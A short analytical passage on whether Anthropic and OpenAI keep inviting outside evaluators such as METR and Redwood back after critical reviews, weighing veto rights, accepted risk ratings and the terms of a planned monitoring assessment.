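METR's reviews of Anthropic have the best record, since Anthropic admitted METR again after the critical review in May and had given up its veto by November. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all three reviews, and nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would keep an evaluator that rejected the rating and called a model too dangerous to release.

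OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its two return invitations during the Hugging Face inquiry came after private drafts, so they show that it was willing to supply missing evidence but not how it reacts to published criticism. It chose METR again in November, which is a good sign, but the task was different, so it is unclear whether the terms are better or worse overall.

Redwood worked with METR on both earlier OpenAI projects but was not among the four assessors announced in November. It may not have wanted to take part, so its absence is not evidence of punishment. If OpenAI and METR complete the second monitoring assessment with a broader scope and the right to disclose redactions, that would be the clearest sign so far that an evaluator can embarrass OpenAI and return on better terms.
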